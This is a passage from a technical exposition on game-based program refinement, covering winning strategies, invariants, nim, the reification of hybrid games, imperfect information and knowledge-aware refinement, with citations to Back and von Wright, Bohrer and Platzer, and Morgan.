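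The growth comes from the number of states, because n yes/no tests can have 2^n combinations of answers, which is about a million for 20 tests and more than a million billion for 50. Each state of the game pairs one of these combinations with a stage that the program can reach, and the number of stages grows only in proportion to the program's length. Once the game is written out in full, finding the winning region takes time polynomial in the size of the game.

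To show that no algorithm can avoid this exponential running time, Mamouras used programs to imitate alternating Turing machines, which are idealised computers that branch as they run. The agent's choices imitate steps where at least one branch has to succeed, and the environment's choices imitate steps where all of them must. An algorithm that quickly solved all the games would also quickly solve every problem that such machines can solve with a modest amount of memory, and some of those problems are known to need exponential time.

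But this is a result about the worst case, and a good idea can make a particular game easy. In Mamouras's example of a temperature controller, the agent sets the mode to heat, cool or off, and the environment can change the temperature by one degree at a time. The temperature has to stay between 67 and 69 degrees. The proof rests on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start of every round: the temperature is in range, the mode is heat at 67, and the mode is cool at 69. To prove that the controller works forever, it is enough to check that the agent can restore this condition after any single round. (Mamouras, unlike Dijkstra, counts a run that never ends as a win for the agent, which suits a controller that should never stop.)

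An invariant can also settle games with infinitely many states, which no algorithm could list. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5 to propose proofs for five problems that combine control decisions with continuous physical change. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked every proposal. KeYmaera X's existing automation had solved none of the five problems. With GPT-5, the prover solved all of them, including one that had taken a human expert three days, and each needed at most eight runs and $24 of model calls.

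In one of these games, a forest department must keep predator and prey populations above minimum levels. It can add animals, but the environment controls how long it must wait before adding more. The department can win by topping up both populations to their equilibrium, where they stay however long the wait. The proof uses the invariant that both populations are between their minimum and equilibrium levels.

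Calculating a strategy for goals in LTLf requires even more computation in theory, growing doubly exponentially in the worst case. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) still describes it as a success story in AI, because the best tools scale well in practice.

For a large AI agent, the amount of computation needed depends more on the model of its world than on the agent's size. A contract that leaves the agent's choices open doesn't describe how the agent makes them, so a neural network's billions of weights add nothing to the game unless the designer includes them in the state. But if the agent works with 50 files, each locked or unlocked, the files alone have more than a million billion possible combinations. A search for a proof that runs out of time doesn't show whether the agent can enforce the goal.

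Designers can reduce the computation by leaving detail out of the model, but they may lose guarantees. Mamouras gives the example of recording only whether x is negative, zero or positive. Adding 1 to a negative number then has two possible results, negative or zero, and the environment chooses between them. If x is −5, adding 1 leaves it negative, but the simpler model can't guarantee that.

Banihashemi and colleagues prove when a strategy found in a simpler model carries over to a more detailed one. Each action in the simpler model stands for a small program in the detailed one. If the agent has a strong plan in the simpler model and can always complete the programs that stand for its actions, it also has a strong plan for the corresponding goal in the detailed model. The agent doesn't need to control how those programs turn out.

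## Turning a proof that a winning strategy exists into a program that wins

A proof that an agent has a winning strategy does not necessarily show which moves the agent should make. Back and von Wright warn that an angel making the agent's choices would always win, but a person or a computer program needs to know more than that a winning strategy exists. The contract lists the permitted moves, some of which may lose. Replacing the angel with a program requires a rule that picks only winning moves.

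### Proving a win in a game that repeats

In many games the players take turns until one of them loses, and nobody knows beforehand how many turns that will take. Back and von Wright write such a game as a loop, which repeats the round S for as long as the condition g holds:

while g do S od

As in other contracts, a player with no legal move loses. If g becomes false, the loop stops and the game is a draw. A game that goes on forever is also a draw.

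A player wins only by leaving the opponent without a legal move, so Back and von Wright use the goal false. No final state satisfies this goal, so the agent can enforce it only by getting the opponent stuck. In other contracts, such a win may indicate a flaw in the model, but here it is the players' aim.

The proof needs an invariant I and a *variant* t, a quantity that shrinks with every round and cannot shrink forever. The agent has a winning strategy if three conditions hold:

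1. I is true at the start of the game.
2. Whenever I is true and t has some value w, the agent can play the round so that I is true again afterwards and t is less than w.
3. Whenever I is true, g is true as well.

The third condition prevents a draw caused by the loop stopping, and the decreasing variant prevents a draw caused by endless play. Suppose the variant t is a non-negative integer and has reached 0. By the second condition, the agent can still play the next round so that t ends below 0. No state has such a value, so the agent can only do this by leaving the opponent stuck. The variant need not be a number, as long as its values cannot decrease forever.

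An invariant alone would not guarantee a win. In another of Back and von Wright's games, the opponent must replace a whole number x with a smaller one, no lower than 0, and the agent must then replace it with a larger one. If x starts at 0, the opponent has no legal move and the agent wins at once. If x starts at 5, the agent always has a legal move and so never loses, but each of its moves leaves x above 0, so the opponent can always move too and the game continues forever without a win for the agent.

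### Nim with one or two matches

Back and von Wright apply the rule to a version of nim. Two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match loses. With x for the number of matches and the agent moving first, the contract is

while true do [x ≠ 0] ; {Move} ; {x ≠ 0} ; [Move] od

Here Move stands for x := x′ | x − 2 ≤ x′ < x, and x never goes below 0. Each round starts with the agent's turn. If the pile is already empty, the opponent has just taken the last match, so the assumption [x ≠ 0] fails and the agent wins. Otherwise the agent takes one or two matches. If that empties the pile, the assertion {x ≠ 0} fails and the agent loses. If not, the opponent takes one or two.

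The invariant is x mod 3 ≠ 1, and the variant is x. The loop condition is true, so the third condition of the rule holds automatically, and the first holds if the game starts with a suitable number of matches. Only the second condition still needs proof. If the agent faces n matches and n mod 3 ≠ 1, it has to play so that it next faces m matches, where m < n and m mod 3 ≠ 1.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the round. The opponent moves last, so every move open to the opponent must leave a remainder other than 1 on division by 3. If the opponent faces a remainder of 0, taking two matches leaves a remainder of 1. If the remainder is 2, taking one match does the same. A remainder of 1 is the only one from which all the opponent's moves suit the agent. The agent must therefore leave x mod 3 = 1, which also ensures that the pile isn't empty.

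The agent can always do this when the invariant holds and the pile isn't empty. If x mod 3 is 0, it takes two matches, and if x mod 3 is 2, it takes one. If the pile is empty, the agent has already won. This completes the proof, and the strategy is now in plain view:

- if x mod 3 = 0, take two matches;
- if x mod 3 = 2, take one match;
- if x mod 3 = 1, abort.

Aborting means giving up the game. When the number is 1, 4, 7 or any other that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, a perfect opponent can win by following the same rule, so the program needs another rule for choosing moves if it is to play on.

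From 8 matches, the agent takes one and leaves 7. The table gives its answer to everything the opponent can do after that.

| Opponent faces | Opponent takes | Agent faces | Agent takes | Matches left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | nothing, because the opponent has lost | 0 |

In all four possible games, the opponent faces 7, then 4, then 1. The agent could also legally take two matches from 8, but that would leave 6. The opponent could then take two and leave the agent facing 4.

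### Keeping only the winning moves

In nim, the winning moves are easy to read off the calculation. For other games, Back and von Wright give a general test for a proposed set of moves. Suppose each round has the form {Q} ; [R], where Q contains the agent's legal moves and R the opponent's, and somebody has already proved with an invariant I and a variant t that the agent can win. A designer may then replace Q with a narrower relation Q′ if it meets three conditions:

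1. Q′ allows only moves that Q allows.
2. Whenever I is true, Q′ allows at least one move.
3. If I is true and t = w, then after any move that Q′ allows and any reply that R allows, I is true again and t is less than w.

Under these conditions, the same invariant and variant prove that the agent can win the narrower game. Each condition is needed to rule out a useless Q′. Without the first, the program might take 4 matches from a pile of 8, which leaves a winning remainder but breaks the rules. Without the second, Q′ could allow no moves at all, and the third condition would hold trivially because there would be no move to test. Without the third, Q′ could be the original list of legal moves, including the losing ones.

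For nim, Back and von Wright extend the test slightly to cover the checks for an empty pile. They then use the first and third conditions to find a candidate, which is the set of legal moves that leave a positive number of matches with remainder 1. Finally, they check the second condition by confirming that such a move exists whenever the invariant holds and the pile isn't empty.

Once the proof has shown that Q′ contains only winning moves, the choice among them no longer needs to be angelic. Back and von Wright therefore specify the agent's program as {I} ; [Q′], where the square brackets mark a demonic choice. A careless programmer, a random number generator or even the opponent could pick from Q′, and the agent would still win.

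The test only checks a candidate, so somebody still has to think of the invariant and propose Q′.

### Why narrowing is not refinement

The ordinary laws of refinement don't cover the step from {Q} to {Q′}, because a refinement has to preserve every goal that the agent could enforce before, including goals that no sensible player would want. With 8 matches on the table, the agent can use {Move} to enforce either "7 matches are left" or "6 matches are left". After the narrowing, it can enforce only the first. Narrowing the agent's choices therefore moves a contract down the refinement order, so that {Q′} ⊑ {Q}.

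The changes that do count as refinements don't help find a strategy, because they give the agent more options or the opponent fewer, and Mamouras points out that the rules of a game fix both in advance. In nim, an agent facing four matches would win if it could take three, or if the opponent could take only one at a time. Both changes are refinements, but they break the rules of the game.

Refinement is too strong a requirement here because it must hold for all goals and all surroundings, while a player has one goal in one game. *Implementing angelic nondeterminism* (Celiku and von Wright, 2003) uses this difference to extend the methods for proving correctness and refinement, so that a designer can systematically turn angelic choices into demonic ones or into steps with no choice. They acknowledge that this is generally not a refinement, but show that it can preserve correctness when the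 context is taken into account.

In the routing problem, whether x := y can replace the router's choice depends on what happens before the choice and what the designer wants afterwards. When the router moves second, the replacement removes some of its abilities, such as forcing x = 0, but the router still wins whenever the goal is x = y. The assignment is a legal move because the environment has already set y to 0 or 1, but it is a winning move only for certain goals.

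Sometimes it is better to leave a choice open. Suppose an agent may replace a whole number x with any larger one, written {x := n | n > x}, and its goal is x > 10. The designer can narrow this to the moves that win and make the choice demonic:

[x := n | n > x and n > 10]

This step depends on the goal, but ordinary refinement applies after it because the choice is now demonic. A programmer can implement the statement by adding 1 to whichever of x and 10 is larger, without referring to the goal or the rest of the contract.

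### Proofs that record the strategy

Celiku and von Wright leave open whether a designer can always find a strategy using their rules. Mamouras notes that they do not discuss a completeness theorem, which would show that the rules are strong enough to handle every winnable game.

Mamouras's own system has such a theorem. Its proof rules carry annotations that record the agent's strategy, so a finished proof includes program text for the agent. Each annotation uses information already in the proof. For example, if one part of a proof establishes that S works whenever p holds, and another that T works whenever r holds, the agent can play S ⊔ T from any state satisfying p or r. The matching program is "if p, do S; otherwise do T".

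The invariant for Mamouras's temperature controller translates directly into instructions. After each change in temperature, the controller sets the mode to heat if the reading is 67 and to cool if it is 69. At 68 the invariant allows heat, cool or off.

Mamouras treats tests and actions as symbols with no built-in meaning and lets the designer list some facts about them. The completeness theorem applies only when those facts alone guarantee that the agent can win. Celiku and von Wright reason about programs whose variables and operations have their usual meanings, which is closer to ordinary programming.

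### A logic whose proofs must supply the moves

Annotations can record a strategy only if the proof contains one, and a proof that relies on the axiom of choice may not. Ordinary logic creates a similar problem even when the agent has only two options. Suppose the environment picks a number p that stands for a computer program, and the agent has to answer whether that program ever stops:

[p := p′ | p′ ≥ 0] ; (a := 0 ⊔ a := 1)

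The goal is to set `a` to 1 if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't. One of the two answers is always right, so an angelic agent can enforce the goal from every state. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program, so no computer can always win this game.

For anyone who wants a working program, the faulty step is assuming "either it stops or it doesn't" without a way to find out which. *Constructive logic* does not allow that step. A constructive proof of "A or B" must prove A or prove B, and a constructive proof that some number exists must provide the number. Bohrer and Platzer (2020) built a logic of games on this principle in *Constructive Game Logic*. Their notation differs from Back and von Wright's, but most of it translates easily.

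| Bohrer and Platzer | Refinement calculus | Meaning when the agent is making the choices |
|---|---|---|
| α ∪ β | S ⊔ T | the agent chooses which game to play |
| α ∩ β | S ⊓ T | the environment chooses |
| ?φ | {φ} | the agent must meet the condition φ |
| x := * | {x := any number} | the agent picks a value for x |
| α* | a loop | the agent decides after each round whether to go on, and must stop eventually |
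| αᵈ | the dual of S | the two players swap roles |
| ⟨α⟩φ | the state is in wp(S, φ) | the agent can enforce φ |

They also write [α]φ to mean that the agent can enforce φ when the players' roles in α are swapped. The square brackets here enclose a game and do not mark an assumption.

A constructive proof that the agent can win S ⊔ T must identify either S or T and include a proof that the agent can win that one. For S ⊓ T, it must include a proof for each. When the agent picks a number, the proof must include a formula for it that a computer can evaluate from the current state, and when the environment picks one, the proof must include a method that works for any number it picks.

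In one of Bohrer and Platzer's examples, the environment sets x to any fraction, and the agent then either keeps x or changes its sign. The goal is x ≥ 0. The natural proof considers x < 0 and x ≥ 0 separately, and a computer can tell which case holds. The proof is therefore also a program that checks the sign of x and changes it if x is negative.

Loops work much as they do for Back and von Wright. If the agent controls the loop, the proof needs a condition that every round preserves and a quantity that every round reduces, and the resulting program also contains a loop. The number of rounds may depend on the environment's moves. In one game, a counter starts at 10, the environment lowers it by 1 or 2 each round, and the agent has to stop the loop with the counter between 0 and 2. The agent wins by waiting until the counter is at most 2. It would lose if it had to announce the number of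 rounds in advance, because it would need at least eight rounds if the environment always subtracted 1, but no more than five if the environment always subtracted 2.

Bohrer and Platzer also treat nim, in which a player takes up to three matches per turn. The proof has the same structure as before, with 4 in place of 3. The winning player always leaves a number of matches that has remainder 1 when divided by 4, by taking three matches when the remainder is 0, one when it is 2, and two when it is 3.

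The strategy appears only in the proof, not in the description of the game. Bohrer and Platzer consider this an advantage because it keeps the description short, which makes it easier to trust. People have to trust the description because a proof about the wrong game doesn't show that the real system is safe.

In Back and von Wright's theory, if the opponent cannot enforce the opposite of the agent's goal, then the agent can enforce its goal. Bohrer and Platzer's logic leaves out this principle, because knowing that the opponent has no winning strategy doesn't tell the agent what to play. In return, every proof that a player can win leads to a strategy that a computer can follow. Their argument for this, which they carry out only on paper, is itself a procedure for computing the strategy from the proof.

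### Games with physical motion

The games so far change in separate steps, but a car or a medical device changes continuously. In *Constructive Hybrid Games*, Bohrer and Platzer (2020) extend their logic to *hybrid games*, which combine choices by two players with differential equations for physical motion.

Requiring moves to be computable is harder when a game involves continuous quantities. Suppose one player cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The chooser can secure at least half by comparing the pieces and taking the larger. A computer can always make this comparison if the sizes are fractions. But if they are real numbers that arrive digit by digit, and the pieces are equal, a program that keeps reading until it finds a difference will never stop. A program can stop after finitely many digits if the chooser accepts a share within some small margin of half.

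Bohrer and Platzer's main example is a car that starts at rest and has to stop exactly at a point g without ever passing it. In each control cycle, the agent picks an acceleration between full braking and full throttle. The environment then decides how long the car runs before the agent can act again, up to a limit T. With the differential equations abbreviated to "drive", one cycle is

{a := a′ | −B ≤ a′ ≤ A} ; t := 0 ; [drive for a time t ≤ T] ; {x ≤ g} ; [t ≥ T/2]

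The car could satisfy a safety goal alone by never moving, or a progress goal alone by accelerating past g, so Bohrer and Platzer require one strategy that satisfies both. Without the assumption t ≥ T/2, the environment could keep time from ever passing some fixed moment by making each cycle shorter than the one before. The assumption comes after the assertion x ≤ g because, in the reverse order, an environment that stopped the clock before T/2 would break its own condition first, and the agent would win even if it had passed g during that time.

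The proof gives an upper and a lower limit on the car's speed at each position. Below the upper limit the car can still stop in time, and above the lower limit it keeps making progress. Bohrer and Platzer prove that the agent can stop the car exactly at g, even though a computer can't always decide whether two real numbers are equal. Their proof uses the minimum or maximum of two numbers, which a computer can calculate to any precision without deciding which of the two is larger.

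No algorithm can find a winning strategy for every hybrid game. People can still prove that many individual games are winnable, with a computer checking their work, and the proof provides the strategy. Language models have started to help with these proofs. For example, Kabra and colleagues gave GPT-5 control problems to work on.

### Turning a proved game into an ordinary program

The last step is to replace the agent's choices in the game with the strategy. *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) defines an operation called *reification*, which takes a game and a proof that the agent can win it, and returns a system in which only the environment still has choices. Back and von Wright had worked through examples of this kind. Bohrer and Platzer give a procedure for constructing the system from the proof, and they prove that the result is correct.

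The procedure goes through the proof piece by piece:

- Where the agent chooses between two games, it keeps the one that the proof picks.
- Where the agent chooses a number, it inserts the formula from the proof.
- It deletes the agent's assertions, because the proof has established that they hold.
- It keeps the environment's choices and assumptions.
- Where the agent decides how long a loop runs, it inserts tests so that the loop continues until the shrinking quantity reaches its lowest value.

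Bohrer and Platzer demonstrate this on a cart that two players push or pull from opposite ends. The environment sets its force L to −1 or 1, and the agent then sets R to −1 or 1. The cart moves at speed L + R for as long as the environment likes. One round is

(L := −1 ⊓ L := 1) ; (R := −1 ⊔ R := 1) ; move

The environment also decides how many rounds to play. The agent's goal is to keep the cart where it started, and its strategy is to cancel the environment's force by setting R to −L. After reification, a round becomes

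(L := −1 ; R := 1 ; move) ⊓ (L := 1 ; R := −1 ; move)

The environment can still do everything it could do before, and the agent has nothing left to decide.

Bohrer and Platzer prove that the resulting system contains no choices by the agent, achieves the goal of the original proof, and guarantees only what the agent could have enforced in the original game. They need all three properties to exclude useless procedures. A procedure that always returned magic would remove the agent's choices and count as achieving every goal, but magic also guarantees things the agent could never enforce in the game. A procedure that returned the game unchanged would preserve its guarantees but leave the agent's choices in place.

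Their terminology can make this look like a contradiction of Back and von Wright. Bohrer and Platzer describe the finished system as refining the game, whereas Back and von Wright deny that narrowing the agent's choices is a refinement. The two pairs of authors use the word in opposite directions. In the notation of the refinement calculus, Bohrer and Platzer's theorem is

finished system ⊑ original game

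The original game is at least as good for the agent, because there the agent can still choose any strategy. In the cart example, an agent in the original game can end a round with R = 1 whatever the environment does. The finished system cannot guarantee that, because it sets R to −1 whenever L is 1.

Different proofs that the same game can be won can produce different programs. One proof about the cart solves the equation of motion, and the resulting system keeps that equation. Another uses only the fact that the position never changes, and the resulting system allows any motion that satisfies this condition. The second system is more useful for real machines, which never follow an equation exactly but may well stay within the limits that a proof relies on.

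VeriPhy, a tool that produces verified monitoring programs for physical systems, accepts only models without opposing players. Reification would make VeriPhy usable on games by turning them into such models. When Bohrer and Platzer published the method, they had not yet connected it to VeriPhy, and they had proved their theorems by hand because proof assistants such as Coq did not fully support the necessary mathematics.

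## Checking what the agent has to know

A winning strategy in Back and von Wright's theory can use the whole state and the rest of the contract. Real systems have less information. A router may be unable to detect which server is up, or a program may have to choose before a measurement arrives. The weakest precondition doesn't record which facts the winning moves depend on, so a designer has to check this separately.

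### Full sight and look-ahead

Suppose the router moves second, as before, but cannot read y. The contract stays the same, because its notation cannot express what a player can see, and wp for the goal x = y still contains all four states. But a rule that ignores y sends the request to the same server whether y is 0 or 1, so it picks the wrong server in one of those cases.

An exercise in Back and von Wright's book has a larger version of this game. The environment sets x to any natural number, and the agent must then set y to the same number. An agent that sees x wins with y := x. An agent that can't see x has to guess, and any guess is wrong for every x but one.

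The other assumption, look-ahead, comes from calculating backwards. In S ; T, the agent makes its choices in S taking into account what T will do with them. Suppose the agent picks a number from 1 to 1,000, the contract runs a long fixed computation on it, and the goal is an output of 0. If any of these numbers works, the game counts as a win, although the agent would need to know the output before the computation had run. A real program might run the computation privately first, or try a number and backtrack. Look-ahead doesn't extend to the environment's later choices, which is why the router cannot win when it moves first.

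Recent work still makes both assumptions. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026), which covers games with three players and continuous motion, assumes that every player has perfect information and uses backward induction to determine who can reach a goal.

### Two games with the same weakest precondition

Two more of Back and von Wright's exercises show how much the formula leaves out. In one game, the environment picks one of three menus and the agent then picks a number from it:

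(x := 1 ⊔ x := 2) ⊓ (x := 2 ⊔ x := 3) ⊓ (x := 3 ⊔ x := 1)

In the other, the agent picks the menu and the environment picks the number:

(x := 1 ⊓ x := 2) ⊔ (x := 2 ⊓ x := 3) ⊔ (x := 3 ⊓ x := 1)

The goal in both is that x is not 2. When the environment picks the menu, the agent can win by taking 1 from the first menu, 3 from the second, and either number from the third, but it has to see which menu it is facing. Always taking the left option gives 2 on the second menu, and always taking the right option gives 2 on the first. The agent also can't settle on a number in advance, because each number is missing from one of the menus.

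When the agent picks the menu, it can pick the third. The environment then has to choose 3 or 1, and the agent wins without observing anything.

Yet the two contracts denote the same predicate transformer. Write q₁ for "the goal allows x = 1", and q₂ and q₃ likewise. The agent can enforce the goal in the two games under these conditions:

(q₁ or q₂) and (q₂ or q₃) and (q₃ or q₁)

(q₁ and q₂) or (q₂ and q₃) or (q₃ and q₁)

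Both conditions hold exactly when the goal allows at least two of the three numbers. Each contract therefore refines the other, and no calculation with weakest preconditions can distinguish them. But they differ for an agent that cannot see the menu. If the environment picks the menu, either blind rule can end in 1, 2 or 3, so the agent can enforce only goals that allow all three. If the agent picks the menu, it can still enforce any goal that allows at least two.

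The agent needs to know which branch of the contract the environment has taken. A sensor that reported every variable would not show this, because x still has its starting value when the agent's turn comes, whichever menu the environment picks.

### Strategies for an agent with limited sight

The standard fix is to restrict which strategies an agent may use. In *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) specify which states look identical to an agent. Two histories are indistinguishable if they have the same length and look identical at every step, and a strategy must give the same move after both. For the router that cannot see y, the histories ending in y = 0 and y = 1 are indistinguishable, so "set x to y" is no longer an allowed strategy.

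Logicians call this the difference between knowing *that* a winning move exists and knowing *how* to win. The router's information can guarantee that one of its two moves is right without determining which one.

No single run can show that a strategy breaks the new condition. Sending a request to server 1 is a good move when server 1 is up. The problem appears only when we compare that run with another in which server 0 was up and the router picked server 0, even though it had the same information. Properties that compare runs are called *hyperproperties*. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that a logic of strategies with limited information is as expressive as a logic where strategies have full information but formulas can compare runs, provided that formulas do not nest in certain ways. No algorithm can check every statement in either logic.

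*On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025), by the same two researchers, also makes look-ahead explicit. It proves statements such as "for every run of the system there is a matching run" through a game in which players build the runs step by step. Sometimes the statement is true but the player building the matching run has no winning strategy, because the right first step depends on what the opponent does later. A *prophecy variable* lets that player see a chosen fact about the future. This is legitimate in a proof about which runs exist, but in the design of a working agent the variable stands for a forecast that somebody has to supply.

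If the agent moves only once, the ordinary calculus can handle limited observation. The designer splits the environment's move into a part the agent observes and a part it doesn't, and puts the agent's choice between them. The router observes nothing, so its choice comes first, and wp is then correctly empty.

An agent that makes several moves may learn from the earlier ones. Suppose the server that is up stays up, and the router gets two attempts and sees whether each succeeds. It can try server 0 and, if that fails, server 1. To model this, the designer replaces each state with the *set* of states the agent considers possible. The set starts with both values of y, and a failure at server 0 reduces it to y = 1. At each turn, the agent needs one move that works for every state in the set.

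It takes less work to simplify the model as Mamouras does, dropping the hidden variable and treating whatever depended on it as demonic, but this can lose guarantees. Without y in the state, the environment chooses separately whether each attempt succeeds. It can make both fail, so the router's two-attempt strategy is no longer a winning one.

### What hidden information costs

Keeping the sets takes a lot of computation because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. *Blindfold Games are Harder than Games with Perfect Information* (Jones, 1977) compares two versions of a simple game with one token on a graph. Polynomial time is enough to analyse the game when the players see the token, but the blindfold version needs polynomial space, which probably makes it much harder.

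*Opacity Issues in Games with Imperfect Information* (2011) records that deciding who wins is complete for exponential time in games with limited sight where a player tries to reach a target. This holds even when the game's description lists its positions one by one, although the same problem with full sight takes only polynomial time. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) proves that when the agent can randomise, deciding whether it can reach its target with probability 1 is also at least exponentially hard.

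Most contracts describe their positions compactly, through variables, which already makes the full-sight problem exponential. In *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, Reif (1984) showed that the hardest two-player games with private information are complete for doubly exponential time.

Teams are harder still to check. Suppose the environment sets y and z, one team member sees only y, and the other sees only z. Reordering the moves no longer works, because the first member's choice would have to come after y and before z, and the second member's after z and before y. Peterson and Reif (1979) extended Reif's model to such teams in *Multiple-person alternation*, and no algorithm can decide every game of this kind. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves the same limit for ATL, a logic for stating what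 groups of agents can achieve, when the agents see part of the state and remember what they saw. The proof uses such games to simulate Turing machines.

Several restrictions bring the problem back within reach:

- **Ranked information.** If the members of a team can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees, an algorithm can decide whether they have a winning strategy. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, extend this to a richer version of ATL. But each further group with its own information can add another exponential to the cost, according to *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*.
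- **Public actions.** If everyone sees every action, finding a team strategy is complete for exponential time in the model of *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019).
- **Limited length.** *Constraint Logic* classifies team games as undecidable when play has no length limit. With a polynomial limit on the number of moves they become decidable, though still very hard.

Team members can also inform each other through their moves, if they know how to interpret them. In an example from *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025), one card player can infer a card's rank from the other's action only if they know the other's strategy. For the action to be safe, the player taking it must also know that the partner will draw the inference.

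### When refinement reveals a secret

Refinement can also reveal hidden information. Suppose a program may set a visible variable v to any value in some range, and a secret variable h has the same range. In the ordinary order, v := h refines this program because it only settles an open demonic choice, but it also reveals h. Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, resolves this "Refinement Paradox" by adding a variable H, the *shadow*, which holds every value that h could have, given what an observer has seen.

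| Program | Values of h that the observer still considers possible |
|---|---|
| choose h from 0 and 1 in a single step | 0 and 1 |
| h := 0 ⊓ h := 1 | only the true value |
| choose h from 0, 1, 2 and 3 in a single step; then v := h mod 2 | the two values with the right parity |
| the same program, followed by v := 0 | the same two values |

In Morgan's order, a refinement may enlarge the shadow but not shrink it. Replacing "set v to anything" with v := h shrinks the shadow to a single value, so the replacement no longer counts as a refinement.

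The last row of the table shows that overwriting v does not hide h, because the observer remembers v's earlier value. Morgan derives this from the ordinary laws for visible variables. If v := h ; v := 0 is followed by an instruction that sets v to any value, the step v := 0 is redundant and can be removed. The added instruction can then be replaced by one that leaves v unchanged, so the program becomes v := h, which reveals the secret. If the original program had kept h secret, these permitted steps would have exposed it. A similar argument shows that the observer must be able to see which branch the program takes, which explains the second row.

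In the ordinary calculus, y := 0 ⊓ y := 1 and [y := y′ | y′ = 0 or 1] mean the same thing. On Morgan's reading, an observer learns y from the first but not from the second, so only the second suits the contract of a router that cannot see the servers.

Morgan's theory has only demonic choices, and its observer is an adversary who should stay ignorant, whereas an agent needs to know enough to carry out its strategy. In the 2006 version of *The Shadow Knows*, refinement preserves only statements that remain true as ignorance increases, which excludes "the router knows y". Protecting an agent's strategy would require the reverse condition, that refinement may reduce the agent's uncertainty but not increase it.

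Some familiar rules also fail when goals include knowledge. If h is 0 and the program runs v := h, the observer sees v become 0 and rules out h = 1, so the goal "the observer considers h = 1 possible" is false afterwards. Under Dijkstra's rule for assignments, v := h would not affect this goal, because v doesn't occur in it. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) therefore replaces the classical rules for assignments and tests with rules that treat each as a public announcement.

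Programs that test what an agent knows can fail because the agent has learned something true. Suppose y starts at 0 and must stay 0, and the program sets y to 1 if the agent knows that x = 0. The program succeeds while the agent doesn't know the value of x and fails once it learns that x is 0. An ordinary program that works from a set of starting states also works from any smaller set. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* discusses Sanders's observation that knowledge-based programs can lack this property.

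Later work applies the shadow to larger systems. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (2024) uses it in the proof assistant Isabelle for models of infrastructure with actors and policies. But *On compositional information flow aware refinement* finds that if refinement may also change how programs represent data and what observers see, refining two parts of a sequence separately no longer guarantees a refinement of the whole. It proposes adding conditions that relate the runs of the two programs.

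### Choices that are right only together

An agent may also need to know about its own side's other choices. Barman, Bodík and colleagues (2010), in *Discovering Algorithms in Angelic Programs*, call such choices *entangled*. They illustrate this with a program that chooses five bits, a₀ to a₄, under three conditions:

- if a₁ is 1, then a₂ + a₃ is at most 1, and otherwise a₂ + a₃ is 2;
- a₄ = 1 − a₁;
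- a₀ + a₁ + a₂ is greater than 0.

Of the 32 combinations, eight satisfy all the conditions. In those eight, a₀ can be 0 or 1 whatever the other bits are. The other four bits are entangled. For example, a₂ = a₃ = 1 is right if a₁ is 0 and wrong if a₁ is 1.

Suppose a program's choices can be split into two groups so that combining the first group's values from any successful run with the second group's values from any other successful run always gives a successful run. Then each choice in the first group is *unentangled* with each choice in the second, and separate components can make the two groups of choices without communicating.

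Barman and colleagues introduced the analysis because angelic programs often succeed in ways that no sensible algorithm would. For example, one choice may damage a data structure and a later one may repair exactly that damage. They tested the analysis on a program that visits the nine edges of a graph and labels the points 0 or 1 so that every edge joins a 0 to a 1. The program had 3,888 successful runs on one small graph. Requiring the labelling choices to be independent of all the others split off 37 groups of runs. In one group of 72, the edges followed a breadth-first order, which suggested an ordinary algorithm.

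Fixing a choice in advance removes its entanglement. If a technician and a router need to choose the same server but can't communicate, both can follow a rule, set beforehand, to always use server 0. This works as long as the technician controls which server is up. If a power cut can take server 0 down, the router again needs access to y.

Discarding successful runs can also create entanglement. If the designer of the five-bit program excludes the run 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, a₀ is no longer independent, because it must be 0 whenever a₁ is 0. A designer who narrows an agent's moves to a smaller winning set should therefore recheck which choices depend on each other. The analysis is done on one input at a time, so it doesn't show how a choice depends on the environment.

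### A test for each angelic choice

Deciding whether *any* strategy with limited sight can win requires the heavy computation described above. Checking a strategy already extracted from a proof is much easier. For each angelic choice, the designer lists what the winning move depends on, including variables, branches taken by the environment, and earlier choices by other components. The designer then checks that the real system observes each item accurately enough and before it has to move. If it does, the strategy gives the same move in situations the system can't tell apart, and the original proof still applies.

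| Choice | What the winning move depends on | What the real system needs |
|---|---|---|
| matches to take in nim | the remainder when the pile is divided by 3 | an exact count; mistaking 8 matches for 9 leads to a losing move |
| mode of the temperature controller | whether the temperature is 67, 68 or 69 | a reading accurate to the degree before the next change |
| force on the cart | the direction of the other player's force in the same round | a measurement of that force before the cart moves |
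| answer to "does program p ever stop?" | whether p stops | more than sight of p, since no algorithm can work out the answer for every p |

If the agent lacks a fact that its winning rule needs, another winning rule may work without it, as with the choice of the third menu. Otherwise the designer can add a sensor or a message that supplies the fact in time. If neither is possible, the designer has to move the agent's choice earlier in the contract, before the environment's unseen move, and recalculate the weakest precondition.

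## Checking for wins that do not achieve the purpose

An agent can have a winning strategy, and all the information needed to follow it, without reaching its goal. Back and von Wright give the agent three ways to win: ending in a goal state, forcing the other side to breach an assertion, or choosing an alternative in which one of the agent's own assumptions is false. A win in the second or third way is *vacuous* if the agent never reaches the goal.

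In a contract between two parties, it is reasonable for one to succeed either by doing what it promised or because the other broke an assumption. Suppose a builder agrees to finish a house by June, assuming the owner clears the site by March. If the owner doesn't clear it, the deadline no longer binds the builder, and the owner bears the loss. But courts in many countries would not excuse a builder who had blocked the owner's bulldozers. The refinement calculus has no such rule, because its formula for an assumption depends only on whether the condition is false, not on who made it false.

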